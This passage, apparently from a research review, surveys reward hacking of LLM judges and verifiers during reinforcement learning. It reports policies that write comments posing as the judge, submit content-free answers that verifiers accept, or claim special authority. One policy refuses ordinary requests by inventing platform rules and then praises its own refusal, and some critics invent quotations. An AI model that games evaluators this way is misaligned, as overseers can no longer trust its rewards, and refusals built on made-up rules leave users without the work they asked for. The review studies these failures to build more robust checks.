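A judge can become less accurate during training even if its weights stay fixed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured this decline during reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge saw each problem and solution but no reference answer, and the reward was the share of eight sampled verdicts that accepted the solution. The judge solved about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

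The researchers used the true answers only for measurement. They scored the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FN count the correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN count the wrong ones that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

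An invented example shows how the MCC can fall while reward rises. A policy writes 100 solutions, and 70 are correct. At first the judge accepts 60 of the correct solutions and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.70 and the MCC is 0.52. Later the policy still gets 70 right, but it has learned to write more persuasively, and the judge accepts 68 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.92, and the MCC falls to 0.29.

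In the real runs, the policy's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 0.726 and then fell, while its reward kept rising. When the reward was based on true answers, accuracy peaked at 0.773. The policy trained against the judge learned to insert comments written as if by the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

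These tricks also worked on new problems. The gap between reward on training problems and reward on held-out problems was small, and much smaller than when training used true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may vary less from question to question than the mathematics does, which would make exploits easier to generalize than mathematical skill.

### Reasoning effort

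Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, while keeping the same model. The policy then exploited it faster. Since the number of parameters did not change, this is good evidence that a judge's reasoning affects how easily a policy can exploit it. But a judge that can't work through a problem is also less accurate, so the result doesn't show that reasoning helps apart from its effect on accuracy.

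*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 judges of different sizes on the scores that a gold model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to answers to general requests. Some judges gave a score directly, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned partly by imitating the gold model's.

Policies eventually exploited every judge that scored directly, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, the gold score generally peaked higher and fell later, much as Gao and colleagues had found. The judges that reasoned had 4 or 8 billion parameters, and the gold scores of policies trained against them kept rising. By that measure, a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned was better than a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not.

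But when the researchers read the outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests. It invented a platform rule that banned the request, then added an assessment praising its own refusal. The gold model kept scoring these outputs highly even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to counter the trick. On the creative writing prompts in the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 as judge preferred the policy's outputs to a Gemini model's about 90% of the time, though people who wanted the writing would have received nothing useful. The reasoning judge therefore did not prevent exploitation, because the policy had found an exploit that also worked on the gold model.

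A judge that learns to reason like the gold model may share its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them the gold model's reasoning, policies exploited those judges in ways that the gold model penalized. As in the experiments of Raychev and colleagues, the kind of judge that most resembled the gold model did best.

Liu and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate shorter or longer reasoning.

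| Reasoning effort | Average length in tokens | Agreement with the gold model (perfect = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Judges that reasoned more had higher agreement, and policies trained against them got higher gold scores. But agreement alone did not predict those scores. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly, using rubrics from the gold model, reached an agreement of 89.7, slightly higher than the best reasoning judge. Policies trained against it still got low gold scores.

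### Size within and across families

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used true answers as the standard, which avoids relying on a gold model that a policy can exploit. The judges came from several families, had no access to the true answers and gave a one-word verdict without reasoning. The table covers runs that trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training.

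| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.76 | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.84 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.76 | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.83 | 27% | 89% |

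Within each family, the policy exploited the larger judge less, but size didn't reliably predict exploitation across families. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge ended up accepting 89% of wrong answers, slightly more than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, though the two were about equally accurate at the start. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge that Wang tested, more accurate judges were generally exploited less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and the eventual depth of exploitation. Accuracy doesn't explain all of the variation, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had almost the same AUC but ended 10 points apart.

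No judge in Wang's experiments detectably improved the policy's accuracy on new problems. Accuracy stayed at 33% with the largest Qwen judge and fell to 2% with the smallest OLMo judge. Short training may partly explain the lack of improvement, because grading against the true answers did not detectably improve this policy's accuracy either, though it did prevent the collapse.

The judge's prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the RLSR method, used a frozen copy of Qwen2.5 7B to judge a policy that started from the same model. The task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With three of the four prompts tested, the policy found answers that the judge wrongly accepted, and its true performance suffered. With the fourth, which described the checks in more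 detail, the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program checked the answers.

Simonds and colleagues then used GPT-4o to judge solutions to integration problems. They report that it was less sensitive to the prompt's wording and harder to exploit than the Qwen judge. This comparison is weak evidence that stronger judges are harder to exploit, because the task and the policy changed along with the judge. Even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge raised its policy's score on integration problems by 8 percentage points. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy's score rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o itself scored only 42% on the same test. A judge can therefore be worse than the policy at solving problems and still reward it usefully, perhaps because checking an integral is easier than finding one. Judging is easier still when the judge can compare a solution with a reference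 answer.

### Using a critic to help a weak judge

A developer who can't get a stronger judge may be able to help a weak one. In debate, a method proposed in 2018, a critic looks for faults in a solver's answer, and the judge reads the answer and the criticism before deciding. Kenton and colleagues trained one policy to play both roles. If the judge gave the solver a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r, so the critic gained by exposing errors that the judge would have missed.

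With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the impersonation of the judge did not develop. The solver's accuracy peaked at 0.747, which closes about 45% of the gap between 0.726 with the judge alone and 0.773 with true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This makes training much safer for a developer without true answers, who can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop. Training was slower, partly because half of each batch went to the critic.

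A critic alone helped the weakened judge less than it helped the standard judge. Adding a rebuttal, in which the solver answers the criticism, brought accuracy close to the level reached with the standard judge and a critic. The rebuttal made no difference for the standard judge, whose verdicts were already reliable. Extra rounds can therefore make up for some of a judge's weakness.

But the critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favored long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Against the weakened judge, even short critiques often contained invented quotations and false claims that the solver had misread the problem. In some runs, the critic's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but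 it learned from the reward to attack them anyway. Kenton and colleagues expect the players in debate training to end up exploiting the judge unless something restricts them. They cite a similar experiment on easier problems in which the solver's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

A critic also helps only if the judge uses it properly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, without any training. In the baseline, the judge read the solver's answer and defense. Adding a critic made the judge clearly more accurate in three pairs, where the judge endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. In the other two pairs, with gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B as judges, the critic made no measurable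 difference.

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critique to read. Without a critique, gpt-oss-20B did its own check in 67–82% of its correct verdicts, compared with 16–31% when it had one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later post by the same researchers, similarly reports that debate helped only if the judge was above some threshold of capability. The weakest judges may therefore benefit least from a critic, even though they most need help.

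Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that an untrained critic did no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-n selection in place of training because it takes less compute, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as solver and critic and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as the main judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy. Adding a prompted critic removed this effect, and optimizing the critic as well added no measurable benefit. The experiment used only 28 questions, and selecting from at most 20 solutions applies far less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning. A fixed critic may be enough until the solver learns to exploit the critic as well as the judge.

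Better critics may not be enough if their critiques don't change the judge's verdicts. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the true answers, it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones fairly well. When they instead rewarded it for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, possibly because the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or rarely changed in response to critiques.

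## Small and simple checkers that resist exploitation

When a reference answer is available, a program or a very small model can often check a policy's answers. Some of these checkers have been harder to exploit than judges many times their size, which is the best evidence against the view that weaker objectives are easier to exploit.

### DeepSeek's choice of rules

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek, popularized rule-based rewards for training models to reason. For mathematics, the policy had to write its final answer in a set format so that a program could compare it with the reference. For programming, the developers ran the policy's code against test cases. A second reward, with the same weight, checked only that the policy had put its reasoning between the required tags.

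DeepSeek's developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. Their first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps on 512 outputs each, more than 5 million outputs in total, so the policy had many chances to come across even a rare error in the reward. A few months earlier, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had also reported that policies trained against models that score each step of a solution learned to write nonsense or add needless steps.

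DeepSeek did use learned reward models for helpfulness and safety in the final version of R1. The helpfulness model had the same architecture as R1, so it was not small compared with the policy. DeepSeek still used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because its developers found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

### How accurate rule-based checkers are

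A checker's precision is the share of its accepted answers that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Huang and colleagues measured both for three common mathematical checkers, on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, and these closely matched the verdicts of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers. Precision was at least 98% on every dataset, but recall varied widely.

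| Checker | Average recall on four mathematical datasets | Recall on general science |
|---|---|---|
| VERL | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 93% | 47% |

The VERL checker mostly compares strings of characters, while the other two can interpret mathematical notation. A typical mistake is to reject 45° because the reference answer is π/4. A checker's settings also affect how many correct answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of correct answers, all rewritten in equivalent forms.

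A policy may change the format of its answers when a checker wrongly rejects them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy started answering in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English. That isn't exploitation, because the answers were correct. But a program that compares only final answers can also reward a policy for reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning.

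Rules become exploitable when they test something easier than the real task. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models were supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tested only their labels for individual cases. After training, one model listed labels instead of a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Tests of code also leave gaps. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, an attacker that could revise its attempts found an incorrect patch that passed the tests. Even a formal proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem.

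Rule-based checkers can also have ordinary bugs. One checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, tool calls and code, and found that search and a simple form of reinforcement learning could exploit them to get high rewards for wrong answers. It recommends fuzzing the checker before training, which means testing it on many unusual inputs.

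### A more accurate verifier that was easier to exploit

Huang and colleagues combined a rule-based checker with a language model to recover correct answers that the rules rejected. The rules judged each answer first, and the language model rechecked the ones they rejected. In this design, the rules offer little protection against content-free answers, because the language model can still accept them after the rules reject them.

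Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The first was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model. The second was the same model fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own written evaluations whose verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning raised precision from 68% to 73% and recall from 49% to 62% on answers that the rules had not accepted.

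The more accurate, fine-tuned verifier failed in training. After about 450 steps, the policy's reward rose sharply while the reward GPT-4o would have given fell steeply, because the policy was submitting answers with no content instead of solving the problems. With the less accurate original verifier, the two rewards stayed close together. The fine-tuned verifier failed in the same way on a second mathematical dataset after about 400 steps, and on general science questions after about 200.

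Fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference, because the two versions also had different prompts. The original was given only the reference and the policy's answer, with an instruction to reject nonsensical answers. The fine-tuned version was also given the question, but not that instruction. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) later found exploitation on hard problems in all three runs with the fine-tuned verifier and one of three with the original, but they kept the different prompts.

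### Small verifiers that output only a verdict

Both of those verifiers were generative. Huang and colleagues also tested two discriminative verifiers from the xVerify series, which give only a verdict. They gave each verifier 13 kinds of content-free answer to 471 problems and measured how often it accepted them.

| Verifier | 3 billion parameters or fewer | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
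|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 6.2% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 23.7% | 22.8% | – | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 12.3% | 8.6% | 1.8% | – |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 18.8% | – | – | – |
| General-Verifier (generative) | 7.7% | – | – | – |
| xVerify (discriminative) | 0.1% (0.5 billion), 0.4% (3 billion) | – | – | – |

Within each family of untrained judges, the larger ones were harder to fool. But the 72-billion-parameter math judge accepted more bad answers than the 1.5-billion-parameter general judge, and the smallest verifier in the table accepted the fewest.

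The discriminative verifiers also resisted exploitation during training. When the 3-billion-parameter xVerify replaced the generative verifier in the hybrid, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward GPT-4o assigned at every checkpoint through step 550. GPT-4o is an imperfect standard, since *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that it accepted 14.6% of content-free answers. But the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024, which has known answers, also rose during training and reached 21.7%.

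In a harder test, Lyu and colleagues used the 0.5-billion-parameter version as the only reward, with no rule-based checker, for policies they had first trained to sometimes give content-free answers. None of the six runs led to exploitation.

### Does writing before the verdict cause the weakness?

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. One is that the policy can influence a generative verifier's reasoning. An answer with no content can cause errors in that reasoning, which then lead to a wrong verdict. In one of their examples, the verifier described such an answer as if it contained the reference value, then concluded that the two were equal.

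Their other explanation is that the two kinds of verifier are trained differently. A discriminative verifier learns only to separate correct answers from wrong ones, which should teach it to ignore tone and other irrelevant features. A generative verifier has to learn to write whole evaluations, and may pick up misleading stylistic cues.

Zhao and colleagues found that many judges that give only a verdict can still be exploited, which suggests that written reasoning is not the main problem. They gave judges ten content-free answers to problems from five benchmarks, along with the question and the reference answer. The general-purpose judges had to reply with only yes or no, yet Llama 3 70B accepted 81% of the answers and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 67%.

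Zhao and colleagues had some judges reason before giving a verdict, and took the majority verdict of five replies. The average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B was fooled fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, although on GSM8K it rose from 87.6% to 95.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Written reasoning can therefore make a judge easier to fool, but removing it is not enough to make a judge robust.

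The training explanation has better support. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on 160,000 direct verdicts. It accepted 1.1% of the content-free answers, compared with 12.6% for the original. It was also far more robust than its teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, which had produced the verdicts. Perhaps the teacher's weakness didn't carry over because the answers in the training data were mostly ordinary attempts at the problems.

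Zhao and colleagues then added 20,000 answers to the training data, each cut off after the first sentence and marked as wrong, and trained new verifiers. The 7-billion-parameter verifier accepted 0.1% of content-free answers and the 32-billion-parameter one accepted 0.8%, so the extra size didn't help here. On ordinary answers, the smaller verifier's verdicts agreed with people's as well as GPT-4o's did, so it wasn't just rejecting everything.

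The choice of training examples may matter as much as the form of the output. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained their verifier on about 43,000 examples, with answers from 15 language models to questions from 17 benchmarks. They rewrote many answers in equivalent forms so that the verifier would learn to ignore differences in format. The generative verifier that failed in Huang and colleagues' experiment had learned from 1,000 questions in a single dataset. None of these studies trained the same model on the same examples with and without written reasoning, so the separate effects of training examples and output form remain unknown.

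The reference answer probably also helps these checkers resist exploitation. In experiments by Wang and by Liu and colleagues, policies exploited judges that gave direct scores or one-word verdicts, but those judges had no reference answer.

### False positives in judges of different sizes

Zhao and colleagues began their study after a training run judged by Qwen2.5-72B collapsed. About 94% of the trained policy's outputs were the same content-free phrase, and the judge accepted roughly 90% of all outputs. They then tested seven Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes. The table also gives each judge's agreement with GPT-4o on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

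| Parameters | Content-free answers accepted | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Fewest | 0.10 |
| 1.5 billion | Many more | 0.83 |
| 3 billion | Many more | 0.81 |
| 7 billion | Few (12.6%) | 0.85 |
| 14 billion | Few | 0.92 |
| 32 billion | Many again | 0.90 |
| 72 billion | Many again (66.8%) | 0.89 |

The 0.5-billion-parameter judge is robust but almost useless. It was right only 55% of the time on VerifyBench, a set of answers for judges to mark as correct or incorrect, while the 72-billion-parameter judge was right 94% of the time. Small size alone doesn't explain its low accuracy, because the smallest xVerify model also has 0.5 billion parameters and was right 98.5% of the time when Lyu and colleagues tested it on a balanced set of correct and wrong answers.

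In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues suggest why the rates might rise and fall. The smallest judge may compare the text literally and reject anything that looks different from the reference. Judges with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters may detect a loose similarity but be unable to check the details, so they accept too much. Those with 7 or 14 billion can make the comparison properly. The largest judges may solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the answer they were supposed to check. Zhao and colleagues occasionally saw Claude 4 do this.

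They tested the last idea by leaving the question out of the prompt, so the judge had nothing to solve. The table shows the share of content-free answers each judge accepted.

| Benchmark | 72 billion, with question | 72 billion, without | 7 billion, with question | 7 billion, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME 1983–2024 | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
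| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

The question clearly caused most of the errors on mathematics, but the large judge may only have been checking whether the reference answer suited the question, rather than solving the problem. A judge that replies with one word has little room to work through a competition problem, yet this one still accepted 54% of the content-free answers on AIME. The smaller judge's rates also fell by large proportions, so the effect is not limited to large models. The hypothesis also can't explain why the large judge still accepted half of the content-free answers on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, without seeing the question.

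### Why two studies disagree about the same model

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the bad answers in Huang and colleagues' test and 66.8% in Zhao and colleagues' test. The two tests used different bad answers, but the prompts more likely explain such a large gap. Huang and colleagues' standard prompt for untrained judges left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers. They describe it as the prompt for their 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter judges and don't give a separate one for Qwen2.5-72B, so it is not certain that they used it with that model.

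Zhao and colleagues' results with the question left out of the prompt fit this account. On their three mathematical benchmarks, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.9% of content-free answers on average, and the 7-billion-parameter judge 2.3%. The larger judge was slightly harder to fool, as in Huang and colleagues' test, which used only mathematical problems. At least for mathematics, the largest judge's poor result seems to come from an interaction between its size and the prompt. Zhao and colleagues ran this comparison at only two sizes, so it's unclear whether the rise at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters would also disappear.

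Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt doesn't always prevent exploitation. Lyu and colleagues used Huang and colleagues' shorter prompt with two judges from 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one particular content-free answer on 84.7% of problems and almost never accepted any other content-free answer. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each such answer on at most 1.5% of problems. The first judge has more parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them at a time, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

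A judge sometimes needs the question as well. For example, whether "3" and "180" are the same answer depends on whether the question asked for hours or minutes. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out for mathematics but advise caution elsewhere. The xVerify models and Zhao and colleagues' own verifiers are all given the question and are still very hard to fool, so suitable training can make leaving it out unnecessary.

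### Rules and judges since DeepSeek-R1

In their 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi still consider resistance to hacking a sound reason to choose rule-based rewards. Many developers now keep the rules and add a model where the rules fall short. TinyV, for example, runs a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier only when the rules reject an answer, which adds about 6% to the time of each training step. Its developers do not report how often the verifier accepts wrong answers, although the failure of Huang and colleagues' hybrid showed that this rate matters most for exploitation.

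A similar weakness appeared in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents whose verifier uses an AI judge for some of its checks. When the developers used this verifier as a reward, the agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, and the judge wrongly accepted them. The developers stopped this by adding a task-independent check on the style of the agent's output.

In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers tried to make the judge itself more robust by searching for content-free answers that fooled it and then fine-tuning it to reject them. Across ten training runs, this lowered the average number of false positives from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. A new search still found content-free answers that the improved judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

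Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Mathematics suits small checkers unusually well because many problems have a single short answer. A medical explanation or a short story often has no reference answer that a small checker could use.

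## The strength of the policy and what it can find

Huang and colleagues tested two 1.5-billion-parameter verifiers that each accepted more than a tenth of the content-free answers in a static test, but their policy exploited only one of them. In training, the policy has to write the bad answers itself, so a flaw does no damage if the policy never writes an answer that triggers it.

### Exposure

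Lyu and colleagues turned this idea into a number that developers can calculate before training. Suppose the policy writes N responses per training step, a share p of them follow some bad pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern with probability FPR, its false-positive rate. The pattern then earns

exposure = N · p · FPR

rewarded responses per step on average. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a pattern only after rewarding it, so the pattern with the highest exposure should be the first one the policy exploits.

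In one run, the policy wrote 256 responses per step and could find two bad patterns. One was to assert that the answer was correct without working it out, and the other was to claim special authority for the answer.

| Pattern | Share of the policy's responses | Judge's false-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |

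The policy began exploiting the claim of authority at step 60, and the bare assertion disappeared from its outputs. An audit of the judge alone, though, would identify the bare assertion as the worse flaw.

### Testing the prediction

The policy in these experiments was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with the judge's verdict as its only reward. Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 patterns of content-free answer. The unmodified policy produced them only 19 times in 174,760 responses. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than for any pattern that a policy exploited first.

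They therefore planted the patterns. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with content-free ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy so that each pattern appeared once at each percentage.

The main experiment had 36 runs and seven judges. Four judges each trained all three versions of the policy on hard problems and on easy ones, for 24 runs. Three more judges, held back to test whether the predictions carried over, trained the same versions on hard problems only. The other three runs were controls with nothing planted. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of outputs that were wrong, followed the pattern and got past the judge rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two checks in a row.

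Policies exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The judge's false-positive rate alone would have predicted that pattern in 6 of the runs, and the policy's own rate alone in 2. In 5 runs, the pattern was highest on neither measure.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. It began after a pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps needed. On the fitted curve, exploitation begins after about 140 steps for a pattern with an exposure of 2 and just under 70 steps for one with an exposure of 4.

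Lyu and colleagues then repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright, as a developer might do after an audit. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited, and the policy switched to another with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

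The judge's worst flaw can still matter later in training. In six further runs with two planted patterns each, exposure again correctly predicted which pattern the policy exploited first, but in three of them the other pattern had taken over by step 300. The algorithm compares each response with the average of its group. Once the claim of authority fills most of a group, the average reward approaches 61%, so a pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time still earns more than the average. The second pattern can take over only if the policy still writes it occasionally.

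### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 runs that showed exploitation used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It had solved the easy problems five to seven times. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, only the run on hard problems showed exploitation.

The algorithm explains much of this, because it also divides each response's lead over its group's average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q, an accepted response gets an advantage of

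√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

At the start of training, the judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and about 64% of responses to easy ones, which gives accepted responses advantages of about 1.9 and 0.7 respectively. An accepted exploit on a hard problem therefore pushes the policy more than two and a half times as strongly, because it is often one of the few responses in its group to receive a reward. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, which may account for some of the difference.

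"Hard" here means hard for this policy. A stronger policy would solve more of the same problems honestly, so its exploits would stand out less from the rest of the group. This is one reason to expect stronger policies to exploit a given judge less, at least until developers give them harder problems.

### What the judge's accuracy predicted

Lyu and colleagues compared predictors over all patterns using the AUC, here the probability that a predictor ranks a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure scored 0.974, the false-positive rate 0.937 and the policy's own rate 0.847. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers scored 0.379, so by this measure more accurate judges were slightly more likely to be exploited.

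That last figure deserves some caution because a judge's accuracy is the same for all 14 patterns and so can't help to choose between them. The four judges' accuracies also ranged only from 93% to 98.5%. The most accurate judge was the one that no policy exploited.

The two verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested, an original and its fine-tuned version, allow a cleaner comparison. Both faced the same three starting policies, so any difference had to come from the verifier. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted two of the planted patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in only one, because the original accepted less of what these policies were likely to write.

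The false-positive rate came close to exposure partly because planting kept the patterns' doses within a factor of about 13 of one another. In an ordinary policy, some patterns may be thousands of times rarer than others. All of this evidence also comes from one small policy and a list of patterns that researchers already knew. A larger policy may find exploits that researchers don't know about.

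### What changes when the policy gets stronger

A stronger policy can change both parts of the exposure formula. It may write less nonsense and more plausible mistakes, which may be harder for the judge to catch.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the second effect without any training. It used 15 language models, most with 2 to 72 billion parameters, both to solve problems and to judge one another's solutions without a reference answer. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. As the solver got stronger, the judges recognized its correct answers only slightly more often but caught a much smaller share of its wrong ones, so a judge's false-positive rate depends on the solver it is judging.

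A higher false-positive rate doesn't necessarily mean that more bad outputs get through, because a stronger policy also makes fewer mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a weak policy is wrong 60% of the time and the judge accepts 20% of its errors, while a strong policy is wrong 20% of the time and the judge accepts 40% of its errors. Accepted errors then make up 12% of the weak policy's outputs and 8% of the strong policy's. Reinforcement learning could change this balance because it makes accepted errors more common.

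### Larger policies against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. Both policies reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger policy gained less from training, since it started from a higher gold score. The team had expected it to overoptimize sooner.

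The results were similar with a reward model of 3 billion parameters. That reward model is larger than one policy and smaller than the other, so if it mattered whether the policy or the reward model was larger, the difference should have appeared here.

Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on what training with a KL penalty does in the ideal case. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy gives each output y a probability proportional to

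π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting policy and r the reward model's score. The size of the policy affects only π₀. A larger model imitates the human demonstrations better and so starts from a better place, but the reward model's errors enter through r in exactly the same way. They offer this as a hypothesis, and two sizes are few.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical run with the weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, using policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. At every size, about 39% of the newly credited criteria were incorrect at the first checkpoint, and the figure rose by about 25 percentage points during training.

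That rate is a share of new credits, so it doesn't measure how good the final answers were. All three policies ended with similar rewards from GPT-4o-mini, but the larger ones got higher rewards from the panel of stronger models. So the overall gap between the two rewards was smaller for the larger policies, even though the same share of their new credits was false. There was only one run per size.

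Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies began to decline sooner than smaller ones, but only when the judge reasoned before its verdict. They trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using judges with 4 billion. With the reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating near step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run. The largest policy still had the highest peak, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have preferred it. With a judge of the same size that gave only a verdict, the larger policies kept their advantage and showed no early decline.

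Raychev and colleagues say that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that they can't establish this from their runs. They measured time in training steps, and a larger policy may simply change more in each step.

### Sudden changes in behavior

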